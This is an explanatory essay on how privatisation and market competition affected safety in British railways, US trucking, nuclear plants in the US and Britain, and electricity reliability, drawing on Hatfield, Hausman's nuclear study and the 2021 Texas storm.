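On 17 October 2000, a rail shattered under a London to Leeds express train near Hatfield. The train derailed at 115 mph, and four people died. Investigators at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, reassembled the rail from more than 300 pieces and found that it had already been cracked at or near the surface, BreakingNews.ie reported.

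Engineers call this damage gauge corner cracking. The pressure of passing wheels opens hairline cracks across the top of the rail, sometimes too fine to see. With more traffic the cracks grow, at first only a few millimetres below the surface. Railtrack checked its rails with ultrasound, but the HSE found that Railtrack's methods did not seem to have been developed to detect this kind of fatigue.

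The industry's own inquiry found that Railtrack had known of cracks two years before the derailment, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*. The North Mymms History Project (2023) recounts that a rail in Durham caused widespread concern about the problem among Railtrack's engineers in late 1999. According to Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era*, defects in the Hatfield rail itself were found 11 months before the crash. That rail was due for replacement, but trains were still passing over it at full speed.

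Railtrack was responsible for the track, but a contractor, Balfour Beatty, maintained that section. The regulator's final report criticised Balfour Beatty for failing to manage inspection and maintenance. Building reported that a court cleared the company of corporate manslaughter but fined it £10 million, later reduced to £7.5 million. The evidence points to poor inspection, poor understanding of the cracks and poor coordination between the two companies. It doesn't show that anyone left the rail in place to avoid delay payments, although the payments gave Railtrack no reason to replace it quickly.

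After Hatfield, Railtrack imposed speed limits across the network while it looked for similar cracks. The disruption and repairs cost it so much that the government put it into administration a year later. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track in 2002. Railtrack lost far more than an airline typically does after a crash, mostly because it had to catch up quickly on neglected work.

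### Britain's accident record after privatisation

Hatfield and other crashes convinced many people that privatisation had made the railway dangerous. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, tested this by estimating how quickly accident rates fell under British Rail between 1967 and 1993 and extending that trend to 2003. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, gives the main results alongside similar ones for Japan, which privatised its railways in 1987.

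| Accidents after privatisation | Expected from the earlier trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, fatal collisions and derailments, 1994–2003 | 10.8 | 9 |
| Britain, other fatal accidents, such as trains hitting people, 1994–2003 | 319 | 209 |
| Japan, all train accidents, 1987–2006 | 452 | 331 |

The second British result is strong because the difference is more than four times its standard error. The result for collisions and derailments is much weaker because its standard error, 5 accidents, is large enough to hide a substantial change in either direction. These crashes also killed more people than expected, mainly because 31 died in one collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Evans sees no reason to blame privatisation for the severity of that crash.

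A critic quoted by BBC News objected that nobody can know what British Rail's trend would have been, and that better technology and public pressure might have improved safety faster. The same problem affects any comparison with an earlier trend, including the one for American airlines. Evans replied that privatisation may have caused some accidents but may also have prevented others.

The Hatfield crash shows how splitting up a railway can contribute to an accident, while the national figures show no overall decline in safety. These could both be true if the train companies became safer while the track got worse. But a five-year record of fatal crashes would be poor at detecting worsening track, because rails can deteriorate for years before one causes a fatal crash.

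### One regulator or two

Until 2006, the HSE regulated railway safety and a separate economic regulator regulated the charges of Railtrack and later Network Rail. Parliament then gave both jobs to the economic regulator, now called the Office of Rail and Road (ORR).

The main argument for combining the safety and economic regulators is that a single regulator can allow for the cost of the safety work it orders. If a separate safety regulator orders £50 million of repairs that the economic regulator didn't allow for when it fixed the charges, the track company has to find the money elsewhere, perhaps by postponing other repairs. A single regulator can also check whether a company that spends less than its allowance has become more efficient or is neglecting the track.

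The benefits of different safety measures can also be compared. Evans notes that Britain and the United States both required systems that automatically stop a train if it passes a red signal, even though these systems cost well more than their estimated benefits. The same money might have prevented more deaths if spent elsewhere.

The argument against having one regulator for both charges and safety is that it may accept more risk when it is under pressure to keep charges down, with no second regulator to object. If it has approved too small a maintenance budget, it also has a reason to play down the consequences. Britain reduces this danger by leaving accident investigations to a separate body, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

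An independent review for the government, published in September 2026, saw value in combining the two roles, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Independent review of ORR*. The ORR's July 2026 safety report showed how the roles can connect. In it, the ORR linked financial pressure on Network Rail to delays in renewing track and told the company to show that it had assessed the risks of any work it postponed (Office of Rail and Road's *Rail industry must maintain safety standards through reform, says ORR*).

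### The return to one railway

Britain is now reversing much of the 1994 design. A 2024 law provides for public ownership of the train companies that run passenger services under government contracts. A Railways Bill, still before Parliament in November 2026, would create Great British Railways, a public body that would manage the track and run most passenger trains. Freight companies and some independent passenger companies would continue to use its track.

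Burges Salmon's *The Railways Bill* (2026) explains that the ORR would no longer approve access to the track or set the charges for it in advance. It would hear appeals against Great British Railways' decisions, but mainly on whether they were lawful and reasonable. It could order Great British Railways to comply with its licence but could not fine it for a breach. The ORR's safety powers would stay the same. Great British Railways would also decide how much space on the track to give companies that compete with its own trains, which is the conflict of interest that structural separation is meant to prevent.

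When one body runs both the track and the trains, a bad rail delays its own services, so it has a reason to fix the rail even without delay payments. But it can still run short of money. Network Rail is already publicly owned, and it has been postponing renewals. Public ownership also doesn't settle who is responsible for each risk during the reorganisation. The ORR warned in its report that reform must not blur those responsibilities. The report came out weeks after a collision near Bedford killed a train driver. Investigators were still working on the cause.

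### Trucking after 1980

The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 removed most limits on who could enter the trucking business, what they could carry and where. According to Savage, many small companies then entered, often with worse safety records than average, and fierce price competition drove out many medium-sized ones. The old entry controls had also kept out some unsafe companies, so Congress had to replace them with explicit safety rules. Laws in 1982, 1984 and 1986 tightened vehicle standards, paid for roadside inspections and created a national system of licences for truck drivers.

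The number of fatal crashes involving large trucks then stayed roughly constant while the distance trucks travelled doubled, so the rate fell by about half. Seat belts, better emergency care and less drunk driving made the roads safer for everyone, but the rate fell faster for trucks than for all vehicles. The new safety laws may explain the difference, though the timing alone isn't proof. Truck drivers' injury rates hardly changed over three decades.

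Deregulation may also have moved freight from trains to trucks, which are more dangerous. Boyer (1989) estimated that this shift caused at least 30 extra deaths a year. Jovanis objected that the estimate treated trains and trucks as equal competitors over any distance, although trucks mostly win short trips. The shift didn't last, since railroads' share of freight between cities rose from 35% in 1978 to more than 40% by the late 1990s.

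Competition can affect truck safety by lowering drivers' pay. Many long-distance drivers earn a set amount per mile. At 60 cents a mile, a driver who needs $300 a day has to cover 500 miles, which takes about nine hours at 55 mph. If competition cuts the rate to 50 cents, the driver has to cover 600 miles, which takes nearly eleven hours. Lower pay can also lead experienced drivers to quit. National crash rates can't show how large these effects are, because they don't separate companies that pay well from those that pay badly, and roads and vehicles were improving at the same time.

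A company with a few trucks can also close after a bad inspection or a crash, register under a new name and keep operating with the same vehicles and drivers. Regulators call these businesses chameleon carriers. A railroad can't escape its safety record this way because the ownership of its track is well known.

Some drivers could once evade enforcement in a similar way, by holding licences from several states. If one state revoked a licence, they could keep driving on another. The national licensing system ended this by allowing each driver only one licence. Regulators can do the equivalent for companies by checking each new applicant's owners, addresses and vehicles against those of companies that have been shut down, but this takes more work when thousands of small businesses enter and leave the industry every year.

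## Did nuclear plants become less safe when they lost regulated prices?

In the late 1990s, many American states began to let power stations sell electricity at market prices instead of prices set by a state commission. Over the next few years, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. The other reactors stayed under price regulation, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to regulate safety at all 103, so researchers can compare the two groups over the same years. The sales are therefore the closest available test of how price regulation affects safety when accidents are very rare but can be enormous.

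### What changed for the owner

Benson (2019) notes in *Unbundling the Atom* that a utility earning its profit on capital may neglect daily operations. A company that sells at market prices earns more the longer its reactors run, but it can't pass maintenance costs on to customers.

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour and saves $10 per megawatt-hour on fuel when it stops. Each day of shutdown then costs the owner $720,000. Its managers are considering two measures that go beyond the NRC's rules, each costing $3 million a year. Better upkeep of the main water pumps would prevent six days of shutdown a year. More frequent tests of the emergency generators would prevent none, but would make a meltdown less likely if the plant lost its outside power supply.

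| Change in the owner's yearly profit | Utility that passes on all its costs | Company selling at market prices |
|---|---|---|
| Better upkeep of the pumps | $0 | +$1.3 million |
| More tests of the generators | $0 | −$3 million |

These figures exclude what the owner would lose in a meltdown, and assume that the utility's customers also pay for replacement power when the reactor stops. The utility has little reason to propose either measure or to resist an inspector who asks for it. Market prices encourage the company to maintain the pumps but discourage it from testing the generators.

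Market prices also give owners a reason to move maintenance that reduces output to periods of low demand (Karney 2012). If the price rises to $200 during a heat wave, a day's shutdown costs $4.6 million. Moving the work saves money and does no harm when it can wait, but a manager who finds a worn valve in July also has a reason to leave it until October.

An owner also loses revenue if the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closes its plant, which gives it a strong reason to follow the rules. In 1997, shutdowns for regulatory reasons caused 38% of the nuclear industry's lost output, up from less than 20% in earlier years, according to the 2001 review for the NRC. But managers can misjudge the risk of a shutdown. At the Millstone plant, they cut costs to prepare for competition by putting off maintenance and letting repairs pile up. The plant was then shut down and needed several hundred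 million dollars of repairs.

### The reactors ran more

Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, used 40 years of operating data on individual reactors. They found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with an increase in output equal to about 10 percent of capacity. The extra electricity was about 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth around $2.5 billion at wholesale prices. Most of the gain came from fewer and shorter outages.

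The increase in output matters when interpreting the safety record, because a reactor that runs for longer has more time for something to go wrong. A reactor that goes from running 80% of the time to 90% runs for 12.5% more hours. If it still has the same number of unsafe events a year, its rate per hour of operation has fallen by 11%.

Market prices may not fully explain why reactors ran better. Davis and Wolfram report that by the time of their study, the three largest companies controlled about a third of American nuclear capacity. A reactor that was sold might therefore have gained a more experienced operator as well as starting to sell at market prices, and either change could have improved how it ran. Studies of safety also have trouble separating these two effects.

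### Hausman's comparison of sold and unsold reactors

By 1999, before most of the sales, the average American reactor had fewer emergency shutdowns and fewer significant safety events than in 1986. Comparing the sold reactors before and after their sale would therefore credit the new owners with improvements that were happening everywhere.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, avoided this by using a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change at the reactors that utilities kept from the change at the reactors they sold:

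effect = (S₂ − S₁) − (K₂ − K₁)

S is the average number of events a year at the sold reactors, K is the average at the reactors utilities kept, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after the sales. For example, if events fell from 1.2 to 0.6 a year at sold reactors and from 1.1 to 0.7 at the others, the estimated effect would be −0.2 events a year. The method assumes that the average number of events would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales. Hausman also allowed for differences in the reactors' size and technology.

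The study used several measures of safety:

- initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- escalated enforcement actions, which the NRC takes for more serious violations
- the radiation that workers received

All of these fell at the sold reactors. Hausman calls the individual estimates noisy, because unsafe events are infrequent, but found similar results with several versions of the analysis. Hausman concludes that safety improved after the sales and that the extra output did not reduce it.

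Hausman's explanation is that incidents became more expensive for owners. Nuclear plants cost much less to run than competing fossil-fuel plants, so they made large operating profits at market prices and lost those profits whenever they shut down. New owners may have improved maintenance and management to keep the plants running, which would also have prevented incidents.

Some of the measures could improve without making a serious accident less likely. Workers receive much of their radiation dose during outages, when they enter parts of the plant that are off limits while the reactor runs, so shorter outages alone can reduce the dose. The number of enforcement actions depends partly on what inspectors look for.

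Hausman's explanation also depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. Some separate evidence suggests that the regulator's attention matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating-licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. The result held after allowing for many other differences between reactors, but the longer reviews may not have caused the better records.

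### The replication

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the effect of deregulation on initiating events, which they define as unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. It was not significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009.

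Dropping years from a study makes its estimates less precise, so losing statistical significance doesn't prove the effect was zero. But the typical sale took place in 2001, so if new owners had quickly made emergency shutdowns less common, the improvement should have appeared well before 2008. An effect that depends on two later years could easily be due to chance or to something else that happened in those years.

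Hausman answered the criticisms in *Comment* (2019), published in the same journal. The two sides dispute whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse, even though the reactors were running for more hours. Lei and Tsai's criticism concerns initiating events, so it does not affect Hausman's results on fires, enforcement and radiation, though those are noisy too. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the sales did not cause a large increase in everyday incidents, but only weak evidence that they reduced them.

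### What happened at British nuclear plants

Britain took a different route to a competitive electricity market. In 1989 the government left nuclear plants out of its sale of the electricity industry because it doubted they would be profitable. After their performance improved, the government privatised the eight newer stations in 1996 as British Energy.

The 2001 review for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared British nuclear power with American aviation and railways to see what might go wrong when American nuclear plants faced competition. The researchers read published studies, interviewed managers, union representatives and safety regulators, and in Britain also used safety audits. They made no statistical estimates of their own and looked mainly for possible harm, so their findings show how competition can damage safety but not how often it does.

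The researchers found that safety was best maintained where it also helped produce revenue. The manager of the Sizewell B station told them that under the old system, staff had hurried to restart the reactor after a shutdown. Restarting still mattered in the new market, but failing to deliver electricity already sold was so expensive that managers now told staff to work slowly and avoid mistakes. The researchers saw no sign at Sizewell that the company was putting off maintenance.

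British Energy's own figures from this period are less informative. Automatic shutdowns fell from 2.8 to 2.7 per 7,000 hours of operation between 1996–97 and 1997–98, which is too small a change to mean much. Reportable abnormal events rose from 3.9 to 5.8 per station. The company thought staff might be reporting more of their mistakes because it had stopped blaming them.

The most serious problems involved staffing. Before privatisation, the two companies that became British Energy's subsidiaries had promised the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the safety regulator, that they would change as little as possible. Three months after privatisation, both began large staff cuts. They expected to have less work, but staff left the English subsidiary even though its total workload had not fallen.

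When inspectors audited the company in 1999, they found that contractors had filled many of the gaps, including former employees who had just been paid to leave. The remaining staff had to supervise the contractors as well as do their own work, and some worked long hours that the company didn't record. In some technical areas, only one expert was left. The company had also weakened its own safeguards. For example, it might replace a rule that no one could leave until a trained replacement was in place with a promise to provide training.

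British Energy replied that many employees had already found other jobs by the time it realised how much work remained, and that qualified contractors had covered the shortfall. It said the cuts fell on central engineering teams, while staffing at the stations had hardly changed. The inspectors judged staffing at the English subsidiary to be "just sufficient". They told both subsidiaries to stop cutting staff until the companies could show that their forecasts were reliable and that further cuts would be safe.

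Engineers who check designs or contractors' work may add nothing to this year's output, so a company under pressure to cut costs can lay them off without losing revenue. The harm may not appear for years, and by then their knowledge may be hard to replace.

Mergers raised a related problem. British Energy wanted to combine the engineering departments of its two subsidiaries, which held separate licences. Inspectors withheld approval because they weren't sure each subsidiary would still control safety at its own plants. Safety problems had also followed a railroad merger in the United States.

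Staff cuts and reliance on contractors caused problems under public ownership too. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland, remained state-owned but had to operate commercially from 1986. It cut its staff from about 13,600 to 8,300 between 1988 and 1993. Inspectors later concluded that it relied on contractors so heavily that it had effectively given up control of safety to them. It also paid bonuses to the individuals with the fewest reported safety incidents, which gave people a reason to hide incidents.

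The British results might have been worse if British Energy had been short of money. In the first years after privatisation, a levy on electricity from fossil fuels and an obligation to buy nuclear power protected its profits. The safety regulator had also prepared by hiring two extra inspectors, and about 60 of its inspectors worked on the restructuring at some stage. The NRC, by contrast, shrank from more than 3,300 staff in 1993 to about 2,800 in 2000, as American electricity markets opened.

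### Safety approval for organisational changes

Nuclear regulators have long required owners to analyse a change to a reactor's equipment before making it. The British audits led the regulator to apply the same idea to people, in a rule called Licence Condition 36. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear safety in Britain, sets out the current version in *LC 36*, a guide for its inspectors that it updated in April 2026.

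The condition requires a nuclear licence holder to have enough money and staff to run its site safely, and to control any change to its organisation or resources that could affect safety.

1. The company works out which roles and skills it needs to run the site safely. This list is called its nuclear baseline.
2. When it plans a change, such as cutting a department, it classifies the change by how much harm it could do if managed badly.
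3. It explains in writing why the change is safe, in more detail for more dangerous changes, and sends the explanation to ONR where appropriate.
4. It monitors the change and reviews the results afterwards.

The company doesn't need ONR's approval for every change. But ONR can order it to halt one, and the company then can't continue without ONR's consent.

The guide covers several ways a company might get around the condition. A company could split a large staff cut into many small ones that each look harmless, which the guide calls "salami slicing". Companies must therefore consider the combined effect of such cuts. They can use contractors but must keep enough in-house expertise to judge the contractors' work, a requirement known as being an "intelligent customer". The condition also applies at a company's headquarters and to changes in its board, where budget decisions may begin. ONR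 tells inspectors to watch for signs that a company is underfunding safety, such as persistent staff shortages, delayed maintenance and unfunded safety improvements.

This rule addresses a weakness of regulating by results. By the time incidents increase, the people who could have prevented them may have left years ago. But the rule slows changes that would save money without harming safety, and regulators may be no better than managers at predicting how many engineers a company will need. In 2001 the NRC had no similar rule and mostly judged management by what inspectors found at the plants. Britain's arrangements may change, since the government has accepted proposals that will affect who grants nuclear site licences and how, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*.

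### Do minor incidents predict meltdowns?

Researchers can't directly measure how the American sales affected meltdowns. If the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, fifty reactors operating for ten years would have a 95% chance of no meltdowns. If the sales had made meltdowns five times as likely, that chance would still be 78%. The absence of meltdowns is therefore very weak evidence about whether the risk changed.

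This is why studies count smaller events. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* points out that severe nuclear accidents often follow earlier anomalies and incidents, so a plant with fewer incidents may also be less likely to have a disaster. A simple formula shows when this works:

yearly chance of a meltdown = λ × p

Here λ is the number of malfunctions a year that the plant's safety systems have to deal with, and p is the chance that those systems fail and a malfunction becomes a meltdown. With one malfunction a year and a p of 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10,000. If the owner halves the number of malfunctions and p stays the same, the chance falls to 1 in 20,000. But if the owner also neglects the backup systems and p triples, the chance rises to 1.5 in 10,000, which is 50% higher than at the start even though the plant has half as many malfunctions.

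Market prices affect λ and p differently. Malfunctions interrupt output, so an owner has a reason to prevent them. A faulty emergency generator may cost the owner nothing until the plant needs it, unless an inspector finds the fault first. Initiating events and fires mostly measure λ. The NRC also counts failures of safety systems, which more closely measure p, so comparing those failures at sold and unsold reactors would be a better test.

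Companies can also improve their figures in ways that make a plant more dangerous. An emergency shutdown is a sign of trouble, but it also protects the plant when something goes wrong. The 2001 review warns that a company can reduce its count of shutdowns by making automatic ones less likely to trigger.

The owner's losses don't fully solve this problem, because the law limits what the owner has to pay after an accident. In 1987, the Price-Anderson Act required American nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million of accident cover (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987, *Preparing for the Improbable*). A legal limit weakens the owner's incentive to prevent an accident, just as having too few assets to pay for one does. If a meltdown did $100 billion of harm to the public, a limit of $660 million would leave others to bear more than 99% of it, and even a limit of $10 billion would leave them 90%.

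Better backup systems can therefore benefit society by more than they cost but still lose money for a company that sells at market prices, so the NRC has to require them if it wants them installed. Hausman also regards strict safety rules as essential for this reason, despite finding that safety improved after the sales.

Owners have less incentive to prevent even minor incidents when a plant is about to close. A $30 million repair that avoids $5 million a year of lost output pays for itself over ten years, but not over three. Hausman warns that an owner with no future profits to protect might skip such repairs. Competition can hasten closure for plants that cost too much to run, while giving profitable plants a reason to stay open longer. Inspectors therefore have most reason to watch a plant closely in its last few years.

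## Who pays for reliability when electricity companies compete?

Nuclear plants run nearly all year, so an owner that sells at market prices loses money as soon as a plant stops. Some other power stations run only on the coldest evenings and hottest afternoons. Keeping them ready costs money all year, and when electricity companies compete, it is often unclear who should pay.

Under the older American system, one utility owned the power stations and the wires, and its customers paid for spare plants through regulated prices. In *Long-Term Resource Adequacy in Wholesale Electricity Markets with Significant Intermittent Renewables*, Wolak (2021) points out that politicians and regulators then knew exactly which company to penalise for a shortage. In a restructured market, generators compete to sell power, regulated companies own the wires, and in some states retailers compete for customers.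 A non-profit grid operator runs the wholesale auctions and balances supply and demand. Each of these organisations can blame the others for a shortage, because generators can sell only what their plants produce, the operator can call only on plants that exist, and retailers only resell power.

This design is now common. Borenstein, Bushnell and Mansur calculate in *The Economics of Electricity Reliability* (2023) that in 2021 about 69% of American electricity went to customers in regions with such an operator, and about 44% was bought in markets with significant retail competition.

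Between 2015 and 2020, the average American customer lost power for 5.67 hours a year, and faults in local distribution wires accounted for 87% of that time. Those wires belong to monopolies, which regulators can reward or penalise for the length of outages. Power cuts caused by a shortage of generation are much rarer, but one can cut off millions of people at once.

### Why a shortage affects every retailer's customers

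The power flowing into a grid has to match the power customers use at every moment. If it falls short, the grid's voltage and frequency drift, and generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. In August 2003, operators in Ohio could have stopped this by cutting power to much of the Cleveland area, but they didn't, and the blackout spread to more than 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

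Grid operators respond to a shortage by ordering local network companies to switch off some customers. Borenstein and colleagues explain that these companies usually choose neighbourhoods at random, regardless of which retailers supply the customers there.

Suppose two retailers each have customers who need 1,000 megawatts. One has bought all 1,000 in advance and the other only 600, and no spare plants exist to supply the rest. The grid is 400 megawatts short, so each retailer's customers lose about 200. The first retailer's customers lose about a fifth of their power even though their retailer paid for enough.

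If a retailer with 5% of the market pays for one more megawatt of capacity, its own customers get only 0.05 megawatts of it in a shortage, and its rivals' customers get the rest. Wolak calls this the reliability externality. It gives every retailer a reason to buy too little in advance, so generators can't get enough long-term contracts to finance new plants.

### A plant that runs ten hours a year

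Wholesale markets cap the price of electricity because a generator could otherwise charge almost anything in a shortage. The cap also limits what a plant can earn when customers need it most.

Suppose a plant costs $80,000 per megawatt a year to keep, and its fuel costs $100 per megawatt-hour. It runs only when power is scarce, for ten hours a year, and the price in those hours reaches a cap of $5,000. It earns

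10 × ($5,000 − $100) = $49,000

per megawatt, which is $31,000 less than it costs. Unless something else pays the difference, the owner closes it. Economists call this the missing money problem.

When plants close, shortages last longer and the remaining plants earn more. If plants have no other income, closures continue until there are enough hours of shortage to cover a plant's costs. A lower price cap therefore leads to more hours of shortage, because plants earn less in each one.

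| Price cap per megawatt-hour | Scarce hours a year a plant needs to break even |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 89 |
| $5,000 | 16 |
| $9,000 | 9 |
| $20,000 | 4 |

*Reliability and Competitive Electricity Markets* (Joskow and Tirole, 2007) shows when competition among generators and retailers can achieve the best result possible when some customers don't respond to prices. One condition is that the wholesale price reflects the cost of power to society at that moment. If customers lose $20,000 for each megawatt-hour they go without, capping the wholesale price at $5,000 per megawatt-hour violates that condition.

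A regulator can respond by letting prices rise very high, paying power plants to be available, or ordering companies to prepare for emergencies, and American markets have tried all three.

### Very high prices in Texas

In early 2021, Texas had a price cap of $9,000, the highest in the United States, and did not formally require retailers to secure enough capacity. At that price, the plant in the example would earn $89,000 in ten hours of scarcity and stay open.

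But scarce hours don't arrive evenly. An average of ten a year might mean 50 in one year and none in the other four. The plant would then earn $445,000 in that one year, enough to cover its five-year costs of $400,000. Its investors have to trust that the government won't lower the cap before that year comes. Texas did lower its cap to $5,000 in 2022, and at that price the same 50 hours would bring in only $245,000.

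High prices should also encourage owners to protect their plants from cold, but even a $9,000 price gives them enough reason only if they expect a disaster as bad as the February 2021 storm. A storm in February 2011 led to 7.4 hours of deliberate power cuts in Texas. If an owner expected one such storm every ten years, a plant that kept running through it would earn an average of about $6,600 per megawatt a year from those hours. The owner wouldn't install insulation and heaters if they cost $10,000 a year. The cuts in February 2021 lasted more than 70 hours. An owner who expected a storm like that every ten years would gain about $62,000 a year from the same equipment.

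Many plants were unprepared for the cold in February 2021, according to the official inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees American wholesale markets, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards. After the 2011 storm, a federal review had recommended that owners insulate equipment, build windbreaks and train staff for winter, but its recommendations were not binding. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) found that ten years later, 26 generating units in Texas had no winter plan.

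Temperatures in Texas began to drop below freezing on February 8, and far colder weather arrived on February 14. Demand set a winter record of 69,871 megawatts that evening, and failures at power stations rose sharply overnight. Soon after 1 a.m., the state's grid operator, ERCOT, started ordering power cuts, but more plants failed and the grid's frequency kept falling. If the frequency had stayed below a critical level for nine minutes, another 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, which could have blacked out the whole grid. It stayed below that level for more than four minutes.

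For the next two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts, nearly half the record demand, was unavailable. ERCOT cut as much as 20,000 megawatts at a time. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days.

The state's final count was 246 deaths, 161 of them from exposure to cold (Insurance Journal, 2022). Power cuts did not cause all of these deaths, since the count covers the whole storm and includes 22 deaths linked to dangerous roads. But the count may also be much too low. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate from May 2021 that the true number was four or five times the official count, which was then 151.

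Across Texas and neighbouring states, frozen equipment caused 44% of the plant failures, and problems with natural gas supplies caused another 27%. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half as wells froze or lost power. Some of the power cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. A power station could therefore have run out of fuel even if its owner had protected its pipes from freezing.

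Competition alone doesn't explain the failures. In the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool, where price-regulated utilities own much of the generation, 15% of generating units had no winter plan, compared with 7% in Texas. The pool deliberately cut power for just over four hours, partly because it could import electricity. Texas has a nearly separate grid and could import little more than 1,000 megawatts. Tennessee and North Carolina, where most customers can't choose their electricity supplier, also had supply shortages in 2022.

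The high price also bankrupted some Texas retailers that had not bought enough power in advance. Many households had plans that followed the wholesale price. At the price cap, a home that used 50 kilowatt-hours a day for heating would have owed $450 a day. Wolak considers such prices largely punitive, because people can't do without heat in freezing weather.

### Mandatory winter protection

In 2021 the Texas legislature ordered power companies to prepare for extreme weather, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The state's utility commission then set standards based on local weather records. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Weatherization* (2026) gives a winter standard of −17.6°F for Lubbock, in the north, and 8.4°F for Austin, both adjusted for wind chill.

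ERCOT's staff check that companies comply. *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop* (Kezell, 2026) reports that they had made 4,588 inspections of power stations and transmission sites by the end of the 2025–26 winter. They gave companies extra time to fix problems in 75 cases in the winter of 2022–23 and in none in 2025–26.

Kezell, who runs the inspection programme, also compares the storms since 2021. The figures for lost capacity leave out wind, solar and batteries.

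| Storm | ERCOT's severity score | Largest share of capacity out of service |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,887 | 33.1% |
| February 2022 | 324 | 12.6% |
| December 2022 | 763 | 18.6% |
| January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| January 2025 | 475 | 9.9% |
| February 2025 | 467 | 7.7% |
| January 2026 | 722 | 7.1% |

The storms of December 2022 and January 2026 make the best comparison because they were about equally severe. The share of capacity out of service fell by more than half from the first to the second. But no storm since 2021 has been half as severe as that year's storm, so the new protections have not been tested in the conditions they were meant for.

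ERCOT got through the January 2026 storm without declaring an energy emergency or ordering any power cuts. Winter protection helped, but ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) also credits larger reserves, backup fuel at some plants and a market change that made better use of batteries. Demand was also lower than forecast, because clouds kept some areas slightly warmer and many schools and businesses closed. Inside Climate News' *Texas’ Grid Holds Up During Winter Weather* adds that the state had built new power plants and batteries since 2021.

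Federal rules changed more slowly. FERC and NERC issued advice after cold-weather emergencies in 2011, 2014 and 2018, but FERC did not approve mandatory standards for winter preparation until 2021. It later approved a revised version, which took effect in October 2025. The results have been encouraging so far. Grid operators ordered no power cuts during the storms of January 2024, according to FERC's *System Performance Review of the January 2024 Arctic Storms* (2024). A joint review of the early 2026 storms, published by FERC, credits the standards and emergency orders from the energy secretary that made more power available. But NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, warned that the storms had brought the system "close to the edge".

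A mandatory standard applies to every plant, so a careful owner doesn't lose business to a careless one. But inspectors have to check how plants actually perform. In 2021, 81% of freeze-related failures happened at temperatures owners said their plants could withstand.

A power station also depends on fuel that its owner doesn't control. For several days in January 2026, all of New England's gas-fired generation relied on scheduled deliveries of liquefied natural gas, according to Power Magazine.

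A standard that requires winter protection does not provide money to keep a plant open. If the protection adds $10,000 a year to the costs of a plant that is already losing $31,000, the owner has even more reason to close it. FERC and NERC therefore recommended giving owners an opportunity to recover the cost of protecting existing plants.

### Paying plants to be available

Many American markets pay generators for capacity as well as for electricity. The plant in the example would stay open if it received $31,000 per megawatt a year for being available. The grid operator decides how much capacity each plant can be expected to provide, and retailers have to buy enough to cover their customers' highest demand plus a margin.

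Wolak illustrates the calculation with 13 plants of 100 megawatts each. Each plant works 90% of the time, so it counts as 90 megawatts, and the 13 together count as 1,170. If the plants fail independently, they have a more than 96% chance of meeting a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts, which requires at least ten of them to be working. But cold weather can disable many plants at once. If a storm reduces each plant's chance of working to 70%, the chance of meeting the peak falls to 42%.

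The capacity that customers pay for may therefore be unavailable when they need it. PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, compared what plants in the PJM market produced at the peak of the January 2026 storm with the capacity PJM had credited to them. Gas plants produced 82% of their credited capacity, a shortfall of 14,006 megawatts.

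Penalties for failing to deliver can encourage owners to prepare only if they are large enough. Suppose a storm like the one in 2011 hits the plant once every ten years, and the rules limit the plant's penalty to a year's capacity payment. Winter protection would save the plant an average of $3,100 a year in penalties and bring in about $3,600 from extra sales at the $5,000 cap. The total, about $6,700, is less than the $10,000 the protection costs.

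Large penalties are also hard to collect. After almost a quarter of PJM's capacity failed in a storm in December 2022, PJM charged the owners about $1.8 billion. Many disputed the charges, and a settlement reduced them by about a third.

Capacity payments can also become expensive. PJM sets the price for a future year at auction. In the July 2024 auction, the price rose more than ninefold, as PJM expected higher demand from data centres and counted less capacity from many plants. After Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint, PJM agreed to keep the price between about $175 and $325 per megawatt per day in the next two auctions. FERC approved the limits in April 2025.

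| Auction | Year covered | Price per megawatt per day | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2024–25 | $28.92 | $10,600 |
| July 2024 | 2025–26 | $269.92 | $98,500 |
| July 2025 | 2026–27 | $329.17 (ceiling) | $120,100 |
| December 2025 | 2027–28 | $333.44 (ceiling) | $121,700 |

Prices reached the ceiling in both auctions held under the limits, and the second auction fell about 6,600 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target. PJM estimated that the second auction's price would have been about $530 without the ceiling. At that price, customers would have paid nearly $10 billion more for the year's roughly 135,000 megawatts.

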